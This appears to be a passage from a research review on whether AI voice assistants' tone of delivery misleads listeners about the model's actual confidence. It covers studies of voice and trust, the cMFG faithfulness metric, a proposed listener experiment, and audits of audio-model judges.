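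The best large study here on belief in factual answers is *Believing Anthropomorphism*, in which 2,165 people put 20 set questions to a simulated chatbot. Adding a synthetic voice to the written answers made them seem more accurate, but it had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall or on whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. With over a thousand people in each group, the study could have detected differences of about 0.12 standard deviations, so any effect on checking was probably small.

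Perceived accuracy rose less for questions about medication than for most other subjects, and people were more inclined to check those answers. This is mildly reassuring for the tablets example, though the study recorded only what people said they would do.

### Salting the road

In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) asked 218 participants to imagine that they were responsible for treating icy roads. Participants started with a budget of $12,000 and made 12 decisions about whether to salt the roads that night. Salting cost $1,000. Not salting cost $3,000 if the temperature fell below 32°F, and nothing otherwise. At the end, participants received a real bonus of five cents for every $1,000 left in the budget.

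If $p$ is the chance of freezing, leaving the roads unsalted costs $3{,}000p$ on average. Salting is therefore the better choice when

$$3{,}000\,p \geq 1{,}000, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \geq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The forecasts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree. The chance of freezing is one third when the average forecast is about 32.43°F, so an ideal participant would salt only when the average was below that.

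One group saw a chart of the possible temperatures. Another saw the same chart without its temperature scale and read a paragraph giving the most likely temperature, the middle half of the range and the extremes. Six other groups saw the chart without its scale and heard the same paragraph in one of six synthetic voices, three male and three female. Participants didn't learn the actual weather, so they couldn't tell whether to trust the forecasts.

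| | Chart | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | More than expected | More than expected | Fewer than expected |
| Left the roads unsalted when they should have salted | Less often than expected | About as expected | More often than expected |
| Salted when they didn't need to | About as expected | Less often than expected | More often than expected |
| Trust in the forecast (out of 10) | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
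| Average time per decision | 29 seconds | 36 seconds | 51 seconds |

"Expected" here means what would have happened if the format made no difference. The differences in trust were not significant.

Speech led to riskier decisions, which Stokes and colleagues emphasise, but it also led to more needless salting. The temperature at which people switched between salting and not salting was about the same in every format. If the voices had reassured people, their mistakes should have leaned towards leaving the roads unsalted, and the switching temperature should have moved. More mistakes in both directions look more like the result of forgetting or mishearing the numbers. Most people played the recording only once, and only 12 wrote the numbers down.

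Listeners were nevertheless slightly surer of their decisions than readers were, at 85.5 against 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100. Both groups received the same words, but listeners made worse decisions. Speech may therefore have raised people's confidence in their own judgement without making the speaker seem any more trustworthy, an effect that a questionnaire about the voice wouldn't detect.

The voice's gender, pitch and speed had no detectable effect on decisions or trust. But people were about two points more confident in their decisions when the voice was one standard deviation higher in pitch for its gender. The researchers had expected lower voices to raise confidence. With only six voices, the cause could easily be something other than pitch. For example, the voices that produced the most confidence also pronounced the "t" between vowels more crisply.

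These null results are much weaker evidence than the null result from the phone calls. If the groups were equal in size, each voice had about 27 listeners. A comparison of two voices could then have detected only differences of about 0.76 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect. A comparison of all male voices with all female voices could have detected differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more.

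More importantly, the experiment never compared a confident delivery with a doubtful one. Stokes and colleagues programmed all six voices to pause briefly, lower their pitch and slow down on the numbers and on hedges such as "could potentially", so every listener heard roughly the same signs of uncertainty. The voices also came from an older kind of system, a Microsoft service that read out finished text. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to a current model that generates its own delivery.

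The experiment partly replicated an earlier study by the same group, which used a single voice and no chart. That study also found that speech led to more risky decisions, but its listeners trusted the spoken forecast more, giving it 7.6 out of 10. The extra trust disappeared in the second experiment, perhaps because some people found the unlabelled shape confusing.

Experiments with investment games also suggest that a voice matters less once people can see how the speaker behaves. Stokes and colleagues cite one in which the voice did not significantly affect how much people invested, and players responded to their partner's behaviour instead. *Believing Anthropomorphism* reviews another in which people invested more when a synthetic voice had a standard southern English accent than when it had a regional one, but only when the system was giving them good returns.

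*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), however, found that conversations with an AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. It measured actions, such as giving away a bonus payment, separately from attitudes. It didn't vary tone, so the arguments alone may explain the effects.

Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026) reports that 4,100 US adults judged recordings of scam calls by people and by six commercial voice systems. About 16.5% said they would or might comply. Each extra step in the caller's persuasiveness rating multiplied the odds of compliance by 2.58, which would raise a 10% chance to about 22%. How human the caller sounded made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other ratings.

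The article's title goes further than this evidence. Listeners rated how persuasive the caller was, and a steady or urgent tone could have raised that rating as much as the script did. People who felt inclined to comply would also tend to describe the caller as persuasive. Nobody was on the phone with a scammer, so the study measured what people thought they would do.

### What the label "AI" changes

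People may respond to a voice differently if they know it belongs to a machine. Fan and Liu (2025), in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, first checked that listeners could recognise emotions in synthetic Mandarin speech. Thirty-eight people chose the right emotion from five options for 72.65% of synthetic recordings and 79.82% of human ones.

In a second experiment, 53 other people heard short angry, happy, neutral and sad messages from a pool of human and synthetic recordings. Fan and Liu told 26 of them that every speaker was human and the other 27 that every speaker was an AI. The group told that the speakers were human gave trust ratings 1.16 points higher on a seven-point scale. They were also more willing to donate to a cause, and rated their willingness to follow advice about 15 points higher out of 100. Participants didn't donate any money, and they only imagined taking the advice.

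With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only label effects of about 0.77 standard deviations or more. Small studies that find significant effects tend to overestimate them, so the label's real effect may be smaller.

The emotional tone of the message had no significant effect on whether people would follow advice. Each person heard all four tones, which makes comparisons more sensitive, and with 53 people the experiment should have been able to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. But the situation varied with the tone. For instance, an angry voice might criticise a project, while a sad one gave personal advice. These differences may have hidden an effect of tone, so the experiment can't show that tone doesn't affect action.

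Whether a voice is labelled as AI is also separate from how artificial it sounds. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners sorted scam calls into human and AI recordings with 37.5% accuracy, which is worse than chance. They often mistook AI voices with hesitations and breathing sounds for people, and monotonous or flawless human voices for AI. Participants in the larger scam study correctly identified 70.3% of the synthetic voices, but they also judged about two thirds of the human callers to be synthetic.

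If nobody has told listeners what is speaking, an "um" could therefore have two opposite effects. It could make the speaker sound less sure of the answer, but it could also make the speaker sound human, which Fan and Liu's results suggest would raise trust. To isolate the first effect, an experimenter has to tell all listeners the same thing about who or what is speaking.

Labelling a voice as AI may protect people from some misplaced trust. But in Li and Steyvers's model of how people learn to trust an AI, a label would probably lower general trust without helping people tell strong answers from weak ones. As an invented example, suppose an AI speaks every answer in the same firm voice, and listeners put the chance that any given answer is right at 0.85. A label lowers their estimate to 0.75. If the AI's own confidence in an answer is 0.6, the label cuts the gap between that confidence and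 the listeners' estimate from 0.25 to 0.15. If its confidence is 0.95, the label doubles the gap from 0.1 to 0.2.

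## Scoring a voice against what the model knows

Measuring how far a voice misleads requires one number for how sure the AI is and another for how sure it sounds. Researchers have methods for estimating both in written answers. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 language models on how well their wording matched their own confidence, using 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. The score covers only wording, but it is the best starting point for a score that also covers tone of voice.

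### A score for written answers

The method first splits an answer into separate claims. "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two claims, the second stated less firmly.

To estimate the model's confidence in a claim, the researchers collect 20 more answers to the same question. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classifies each one. An answer that supports the claim counts as 1, one that contradicts it as 0, and one that does neither as 0.5. The average is the model's confidence. For example, suppose a model's original answer is "two tablets". Of its 20 further answers, ten give "two", eight give "three", and two only advise reading the leaflet. Its confidence in "two" is then (10 + 1)/20, or 0.55.

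Decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. Gemini rates this too, using scored examples. Liu and colleagues found that its ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 for short answers with an added hedge such as "I think" and at 0.68 for longer texts. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.) The ratings are therefore good enough for averages over many answers, but not for judging a single one.

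The faithfulness of an answer $R$ to a question $Q$ is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence:

$$F(Q,R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

where $A_1$ to $A_N$ are the claims. Suppose the model is certain that Obama is a politician and sounds certain, but is 0.9 sure of the birth year and sounds only 0.5 sure. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, so the answer scores 0.8. The score penalises too much doubt as heavily as too little.

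### Why 0.5 is a bad score, and 0.75 may be one too

A plain average of these scores would overrate a model that is usually confident. A model that is 0.95 sure of nearly everything and always sounds certain would score about 0.95, even though its wording never changes. Liu and colleagues therefore use the cMFG measure, which sorts answers into ten levels of confidence, averages the scores within each level, and then averages the levels with equal weight.

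On this measure, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its score on each answer equals its confidence, and confidence averages 0.5 when every level from 0 to 1 counts equally. Its wording has no relation to its confidence. However, 0.5 is not the only score that such a model can get. If its decisiveness is fixed at $d$, then

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

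| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always certain ($d = 1$) | 0.50 |
| Always fairly sure ($d = 0.8$) | 0.66 |
| At a random level, any level being equally likely | 0.67 |
| Always half sure ($d = 0.5$) | 0.75 |
| At exactly the level of its confidence | 1.00 |

A model that answered every question with "maybe" would have a cMFG of 0.75, but its readers couldn't tell which answers to trust. A high cMFG therefore needs support from a second figure, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

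Without instructions about uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Many hardly hedged, even when their confidence was very low. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. But for 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets and prompts was weaker than 0.25.

Liu and colleagues got better scores with prompts that tell a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging. On one set of trivia questions, these prompts raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. People preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple prompt 83% of the time. This preference suggests a real improvement, but the scores alone are not enough to establish one, because a model that always said "maybe"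 would score as well.

The same problem affects the result closest to speech. In one experiment, cMFG rose by 0.02 to 0.08 when five models were allowed to use filler words to signal uncertainty. The models may have used fillers where they were unsure, but scattering them at random would also make a model sound less certain on average, and that alone could raise its score.

### Newer models, same difficulty

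Models may use hedges consistently but with different meanings than people do. A model might say "perhaps" whenever it is 80% sure, and the word would still be useful to a reader who knew this. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they calculated each model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it.

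The averages were too close together to be much use. Within a dataset, their typical spread was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the models' confidence in single answers usually ranged from near 0 to near 1. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge, the agreement between rankings for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Knowing which hedge a model chose would therefore add little to what a reader could learn from the fact that it hedged.

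*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) also reports that models and people attach different levels of confidence to the same phrases, so tables of what people mean by them can't be used to infer a model's confidence from its words. But a test of whether a model misleads people still has to use the meaning that people hear.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) examines models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Reasoning alone did not make these models better at matching their wording to their confidence, and the prompts that had helped other models mostly failed. The researchers also estimated confidence from the model's internal activity, from the probabilities of its words, and from how often it repeated a step when they reran it from that point. For one model on a set of very hard questions,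 these methods gave average confidence of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, respectively. The same wording could therefore look too timid by one method and about right by another.

### Adding the voice

Only one part of the score has to change for speech. People must rate a recording as well as a transcript. This extension is an illustration with invented ratings, not an established measure.

Suppose a spoken model is 0.55 sure that the dose is two tablets. One group of people reads its answer and rates how sure the speaker seems, and another group hears the recording. Let $c$ be the model's confidence, and $P_{\text{text}}$ and $P_{\text{audio}}$ the two groups' average ratings. The voice's contribution is

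$$V = P_{\text{audio}} - P_{\text{text}}$$

and the match between impression and confidence is $1 - |P_{\text{text}} - c|$ for the words alone and $1 - |P_{\text{audio}} - c|$ for the spoken answer.

| Answer | Rating from transcript | Rating from audio | Voice adds | Match of words alone | Match of spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words, firm voice | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
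| Assertive words, doubtful voice | 0.85 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Hedged words, firm voice | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the wording is almost exactly right, but the voice makes the answer misleading. In the second, the model says "It's definitely two tablets" but sounds hesitant, and the hesitation corrects the overconfident wording. A rule that voices should never sound doubtful would make this second answer worse.

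The close match in the last row can hide errors by individual listeners. The model says "I'm not sure, but I think it's two tablets" in a confident voice. Suppose half the listeners judge its certainty by the words and rate it at 0.35, while the other half judge by the voice and rate it at 0.85. The average is 0.60, close to the model's 0.55, but no listener gave that rating. The individual gaps are 0.20 and 0.30, so the average match per listener is only 0.75. If the readers all gave about 0.40, the voice made things worse, and the group average hides it. One should therefore calculate each listener's gap before averaging.

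*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about text. It treats perceived confidence as a distribution across readers, with one parameter for the average and another for how strongly readers agree. Even this might miss a conflict between words and voice. The paper uses a beta distribution, which can't have two separate peaks between 0 and 1, so it would show the two groups of listeners as one group with vague opinions.

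Comparing audio with a transcript also mixes the effect of tone with the effect of hearing any voice, which may itself change how sure an answer seems. A plain recording, made in a neutral voice, separates the two. If it scores 0.70 in the first example, speech itself adds 0.10 and the firm tone adds another 0.10. But it is only a reference point, since even a neutral voice sounds fairly certain.

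### Where a firm voice does most harm

Now suppose that the model's words always seem 0.60 sure and its voice always raises this to 0.80, whatever its confidence:

| Model confidence | Match of words alone | Match with the firm voice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The voice raises the listener's estimate by 0.20 every time, but this brings the estimate closer to the model's confidence only when that confidence is 0.9. At 0.7 the estimate is equally far off with or without the voice, and at 0.5 and below the voice makes it worse. The listener's overestimate is 0.80 minus the model's confidence, so it is largest when the model is close to guessing, which is also when the listener has most reason to check the answer.

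An ordinary average can hide this. If the model is 0.9 sure of nine answers in ten and 0.1 sure of the tenth, the firm voice has an average match of 0.84. Weighting the five levels equally, as cMFG does with its ten levels, lowers the average to 0.66.

The wording of an answer may not show a model's uncertainty either. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared several text models' stated confidence with the probabilities they gave to their answers. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than those probabilities. The gap was largest when the probabilities showed real uncertainty. Reading such an answer in a firm voice would add to the overstatement already in the text.

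### What tests of speech leave out

As of December 2026, no published test appears to score a spoken model's delivery against the model's own confidence, though several come close in different ways.

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) scores speech-to-speech systems on how well they use the sound of the user's voice, whether their emotion fits, how robust their expressiveness is, how natural they sound, and how they redirect a problem. A system could do well on all of these while sounding equally sure of everything. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, checks the audio a system produces only for whether it says the right words, so an agent loses points for misreading a confirmation code but not for reading a doubtful one confidently.

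Researchers have also studied the other half of the comparison, which is how sure the model is of its answer. In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) compared five ways of estimating a model's uncertainty when it answers questions about sound recordings. They judged each method by whether it separated right answers from wrong ones, and didn't study how the answers would sound aloud.

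The idea of connecting tone to confidence goes back to at least 2021. *Look at Me When I Talk to You*, a study from that year of people's reactions to mistakes by Amazon's Alexa, found that Alexa sounded sure of its answers even when it had made a mistake, so people took longer to realise that something had gone wrong. The paper suggested varying Alexa's responses according to how confident it was. The finding was qualitative, but it describes the problem that such a test would have to measure.

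### How to run a matched-transcript test

A full test would start with factual questions of known difficulty. Existing question sets vary widely in difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5-mini got about 20% of one set right and nearly 60% of another. The experimenter would ask the spoken model each question 20 times, estimate its confidence, and choose 100 answers, 20 from each fifth of the confidence scale. Each fifth should include right and wrong answers where possible, so that the experimenter can separate confidence from accuracy.

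The questions should be ones that listeners can't answer themselves, because people who know the capital of France will ignore the tone.

For each answer, the experimenter keeps the recording of the model's speech and transcribes it. A synthesiser that copies the model's voice then speaks the same words four times, once imitating the original delivery and once each in a plain, firm and doubtful tone. The imitation is a control. If listeners react differently to the original and the imitation, the synthesiser has changed something besides the tone.

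Earlier research suggests which features of the voice to vary. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reviews work linking how sure a speaker sounds to speed, loudness, pitch and pauses, and Kirkland and colleagues' synthesiser can adjust filled pauses, speed and average pitch separately. The transcript given to readers should leave out filled pauses such as "um", because they are part of the delivery.

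Before the main experiment, a few other listeners should confirm that the firm version sounds firmer than the plain one. Otherwise, a null result might only mean that the synthesiser had failed to make it sound firmer. *Hear2Act* (2026), which tests whether assistants respond to the tone of a user's voice, first verified that the intended difference was still there after speech synthesis.

One group reads the transcripts, and five other groups each hear one version throughout. Hearing only one version resembles real use, in which people get to know a single voice. It also stops listeners from comparing a firm recording with a doubtful one. With about 390 people in each group, or 2,340 in all, the test could reliably detect a small difference between two groups.

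### Measuring what listeners believe

A bet measures belief more directly than a rating of how sure the voice sounds. For each answer, the listener states a probability $p$ that it is right and receives

$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

in small change, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This rule makes honesty the best policy. A listener who really thinks the chance is 0.8 can expect 0.84 by saying 0.8, but only 0.80 by claiming certainty. Statisticians call such a payment a proper scoring rule.

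Some people find probabilities awkward, so a second measure could ask whether they accept the answer and let them pay a small fee to look it up. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) shows the value of this, because people using a text chatbot agreed more with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one when it was wrong, even though they had fact-checking tools. It also shows a limit, because some participants always checked and others never saw a need to. The choice to check can't reveal an effect of tone in people who would make the same choice whatever they heard.

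The experimenter should ask listeners about the speaker's certainty only after they have placed their bets, so that the question doesn't draw attention to tone. Listeners shouldn't learn the right answers until the end, because feedback would teach them to discount a firm voice.

To control for accent, voice and listener, the test should use several voices, both male and female, in more than one accent, and record each listener's first language and familiarity with the accent. Researchers should tell all listeners, in the same words, that they are hearing an AI. The user's side of the conversation also has to stay constant. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes a prototype that can adjust its speaking rate to the user's. If such a system spoke faster to a hurried questioner, it might sound more confident to listeners only because the questioner was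 in a hurry.

To analyse the results, the experimenter can fit a line to the ratings:

$$P = a + b\,c$$

where $P$ is perceived confidence and $c$ the model's own. If the spoken answers always sound equally sure, $b$ is 0, whether they sound certain or half sure, so the slope exposes the constant "maybe" that cMFG rewards. A perfect match has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Comparing $b$ for the model's own recordings with $b$ for the transcripts would show whether the voice tells listeners anything about confidence that the words do not.

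### Matching confidence or matching accuracy

A voice that perfectly expresses a model's confidence can still cause people to rely on wrong answers. On the very hard questions in Gani and colleagues' study, the model QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time. Its wording had an average decisiveness of 0.55, and its confidence, judged by repetition, was 0.70. Measured against confidence, the wording was slightly too modest. Measured against accuracy, it was far too bold. (The comparison is rough, because the figures for decisiveness and confidence are averages over steps of reasoning, and a series of fairly sure steps can end in a wrong answer.)

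Much research on text compares how confident an answer sounds with whether it is correct. For example, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures how often strongly worded answers are wrong. It finds that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, while two Llama models were about equally accurate however they worded their answers.

Bringing a model's confidence closer to its accuracy (calibration) doesn't necessarily make its wording match its confidence better. When Liu and colleagues combined two published calibration methods with a prompt to express uncertainty, the match between wording and confidence got much worse, with cMFG falling to between 0.10 and 0.29. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, helped only some of the time.

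For someone asking about medication, accuracy matters more than whether the voice matches the model's confidence. Developers can still compare the voice with the model's confidence to tell whether to correct the model's estimate or its delivery.

The two targets move closer together once a developer has a record of how often the model's answers are right. Suppose tests show that answers the model gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right half the time. The system now has that information, and a voice that still sounds 90% sure doesn't reflect it. Yeh and colleagues use such a record to correct text. They estimate how sure an answer seems, adjust the estimate according to how often similar answers were right, look up hedges that convey the new figure, and have a model rewrite the answer with them. A spoken version would need a similar catalogue of deliveries, each rated by many listeners for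 how sure it sounds.

### Whose confidence counts when two models share the work

When a voice model delegates a question to a backend model, each model has its own confidence in the answer. Suppose the backend's confidence that the dose is two tablets is 0.6, and the voice model's would be 0.9 if someone asked it directly. For the dose, 0.6 is the better standard because the claim came from the backend. The voice model's confidence matters for anything it adds, such as "You can take them with food."

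The simplest approach is to test the whole system by playing the same recorded question 20 times and comparing the final spoken answers. Differences reflect every source of inconsistency, including misheard questions and careless paraphrasing. Outsiders can do this without access to either model. But if the backend reads the same web page every time, all 20 answers will agree even if the page is out of date. Repetition would put confidence at 1.0, so the experimenter would also have to consider how reliable the page is.

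Asking the voice model how sure it is creates a different problem, because a model may be more confident in an answer it appears to have given itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that six open models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the user had supplied the answer and as high as 60% when the model had. The voice model could therefore rate "two tablets" higher just because the conversation record shows that it said so, even though the answer came from elsewhere. The paper's remedy is to present the answer as the user's when asking for a rating, and a tester could do the same with a delegated answer.

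Kuan and colleagues' results are another reason not to rely on one estimate. On general questions about audio, the best methods either grouped repeated answers by meaning or asked the model whether its answer was supported. On questions that had no answer, or that could lead the model to report sounds that weren't there, the best method depended on the model and the test. A careful study would choose its main measure in advance and check whether other measures lead to the same conclusion about the voice.

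### Training a model with a simulated listener

If developers can measure the match, they can also train for it. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) did this for text models by adding a simulated listener to the training. A speaker model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The listener, a second model, read each response with the answer blanked out and decided whether to accept it, so it had to rely on how confident the response seemed.

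The researchers then ranked the outcomes, placing highest those in which the listener accepted a correct answer or rejected a wrong one. Rejecting a correct answer ranked lower, and accepting a wrong one ranked lowest. They trained the speaker to prefer responses with better outcomes, which taught it to sound sure when it was likely to be right and unsure when it wasn't.

The training also helped people reject wrong answers. Five annotators accepted or rejected one model's answers from before and after its training, and the researchers excluded questions whose answers the annotators knew. The annotators accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from before training and 17 of 41 from after. They still accepted 30 of 37 correct answers after training, compared with 31 before. With so few annotators and questions, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Some of it may also come from the trained model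 declining to answer, which it did for about 25% of questions in a larger automatic test, compared with under 1% before training.

*ConfTuner* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence, for instance as a percentage, without using a simulated listener. It uses a proper scoring rule to reward the figure closest to the model's real chance of being right. This suits explicit statements of confidence, but LACIE is the more natural approach for tone of voice because a simulated listener can respond to anything that makes an answer seem sure.

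The same openness is a risk. Before training, the models in the LACIE study sometimes supported an answer with an invented memory, such as having seen a film when it came out. Training rewards whatever gets correct answers accepted, so it could preserve invented memories that support correct answers. In speech, the equivalent might be a voice that sounds as if it were recalling personal experience. Listeners would then judge the answer's reliability well but have a false idea of where it came from.

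Training a voice this way would require the simulated listener to hear the recording and respond to tone as people do. Otherwise, the speaker would learn to sound sure or doubtful in ways that only the simulated listener notices.

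## Can an AI judge hear the difference? An audit of audio models

The matched-transcript test in the previous section needs more than 2,000 listeners, and a developer would have to repeat it for every new voice. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, note that listening tests are too slow and expensive to run at every stage of development. Developers therefore increasingly use AI models that accept audio, which researchers call judges, to rate recordings. A judge can rate thousands of recordings without human listeners, but its ratings of tone are useful only if they depend on the sound.

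### Fixed words, changing voices

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested this in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* with what they call a counterfactual audit. Each item contains one sentence from a user, two recordings of it in different emotions, and two replies from a voice assistant, one suited to each emotion. In an invented example, the user says, "My sister is moving to Canada." A good reply might ask when she announced it if the user sounds surprised, or offer to talk about it if the user sounds sad. As in StressTest, a model can't determine the right answer from the words alone.

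The audit presents these items in two formats. In the pointwise format, the judge receives one recording and both replies, and picks the better reply. In the pairwise format, it receives both recordings and both replies, and matches each recording to a reply. Each format has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The pointwise format is closer to ordinary use, because a user says something only one way at a time.

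Miller and colleagues tested 11 models on 189 sentences. They ran each format with no special instruction and again with an instruction to consider only the tone of voice. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

| Judge | One recording | One recording, told to use tone | Both recordings | Both recordings, told to use tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2 | 65.3 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
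| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 60.1 | 80.6 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 58.7 | 79.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.0 | 47.1 | 51.7 | 54.1 |

The Gemini models could usually match the recordings when they were given both, but did little better than guessing when they were given only one. Most of the other models were close to chance in both formats.

Some of the gap is to be expected, because two recordings contain more information than one. Suppose each recording gives the judge a noisy impression of the emotion, and the impressions for the two emotions are $d$ apart on average, measured in units of the noise. In the standard model of such choices, an unbiased judge is right with probability

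$$P_{\text{one}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right), \qquad P_{\text{both}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gemini 3 Pro's 91% with both recordings implies a $d$ of about 1.9, which should give about 83% with one. It scored 65%, so the extra information explains only about a third of the gap.

The rest is likely because one reply often seems to fit the words better. A judge that picks that reply for both recordings is right exactly half the time. The pairwise format prevents this by making the judge assign each reply to a different recording.

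Longer conversations were harder still. In another task, a user became frustrated after one of two failures by the assistant, and the right reply addressed that failure. Gemini 3 Flash matched 79.4% of these conversations to the right reply when it was given both versions of a conversation and told to look for the change in emotion. When given only one version, no judge exceeded 55%.

### Where the judges went wrong

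Miller and colleagues also tested the judges on each half of the task separately. In one half, the judges chose which of two emotions a recording expressed. In the other, they were given the emotion in writing and chose the reply that suited it. For 19% of the items, Gemini 3 Pro got both halves right but still chose the wrong reply in the full task, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro for 26%. GPT-4o more often failed to identify the emotion.

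This suggests giving the audio judge a simpler task. A tester could ask it only how sure the speaker sounds, rather than whether the voice misleads, then use arithmetic to compare the answer with the speaking model's confidence. This would avoid the judge's failures in combining steps, but not its failures to recognise tone.

The audit is indirect evidence about such a judge, because it examined emotion in the user's voice, not certainty in the assistant's. Miller and colleagues also caution that they relied mainly on synthetic speech, which let them control the tone but limits how far the results apply. When they used recordings of human actors instead, each model's pattern of failures stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation above 0.9. But actors aren't ordinary callers, and they had switched to synthetic speech partly because the actors' emotions were often ambiguous. Miller and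 colleagues call for tests with more speakers, languages and recording conditions.

### Sincere lines that models took for sarcasm

A judge can also respond to the sound but misinterpret it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this in sarcasm in *When Models Hear What They Expect*. They tested two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, on English lines from sitcoms and Mandarin lines from stand-up comedy.

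With audio added to the transcript, Qwen3-Omni missed less sarcasm but also reported more sarcasm where there was none. The sincere lines that the models mistook for sarcasm tended to have higher pitch and more frequent or more irregular pauses. Yet in these recordings, sarcastic English was lower in pitch than sincere English. Sarcastic Mandarin had more rises and falls in pitch and more pausing in total, but average pitch was not among its main features. The models seem to have relied on a general stereotype of expressive speech.

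To test this, the researchers took other sincere lines that the models had classified correctly and applied the suspect pattern to them. They raised the pitch by 8.8%, or about one and a half semitones, and lengthened existing pauses, by about 50% in English. The words and the speaker stayed the same.

The models now called 19% to 41% of the Mandarin lines and 34% to 61% of the English ones sarcastic, depending on the model and on whether it received the full voice or a muffled version along with the transcript. Qwen3-Omni had the highest rate, 61%, with muffled English. When the researchers made the opposite changes to sincere lines that the models had misjudged, they eliminated 30% to 56% of the errors. The original changes also fooled Gemini 3 Flash, but less often, on 5% to 17% of lines.

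A few of these changes of verdict may be ordinary inconsistency between runs. A more serious limitation is that the researchers checked the altered recordings with software, not with listeners. Chen, Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to pitch and duration made people hear more sarcasm too. If people would also misread the altered lines, a judge that misreads them correctly predicts how an audience would take them, even though it mistakes what the speaker meant. A test of misleading delivery needs a judge that can make that prediction.

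### EchoMind and its own judge

*EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested spoken models with 1,137 short scripts whose words give no clue to the speaker's state. Most scripts have three recordings: one in a particular vocal style (such as sobbing, whispering or sounding tired), one in a contrasting style and one in a neutral style. Twelve models answered multiple-choice questions about the voice, then answered questions that required both the voice and the words, and finally replied to the speaker.

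GPT-4o-Audio did best on the multiple-choice questions, with 66% for the voice alone and 68% for voice and words together. Automatic judges scored the models' replies out of 5. GPT-4o-Audio averaged 4.37 for suiting the conversation but 3.42 for using how the speaker sounded, and no model reached 4 on that second measure. When the researchers told GPT-4o-Audio in writing what was distinctive about the voice, its score rose to 4.45, so it could evidently use the information in that form.

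EchoMind also shows how an automatic judge can miss a warm voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated whether each spoken reply had a tone that suited the user's, and three people rated a sample of replies from three models:

| Model | Gemini's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio | 3.35 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.27 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.34 | 2.49 |

Gemini rated the three models almost equally, while people rated GPT-4o-Audio far below the other two, partly because it sounded formal and the others sounded softer and warmer. Zhou and colleagues support the automatic ratings by concluding that human and automatic rankings agree overall. That conclusion doesn't hold for tone of voice, where Gemini missed the largest difference that people heard.

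The three best models in EchoMind did worse when two voice actors recorded the scripts than when a synthesiser did. A judge's score on synthetic recordings may therefore overstate how well it judges human speech. This matters less when the judge is used to test spoken models, because their voices are synthetic too.

### What each error does to a test of misleading tone

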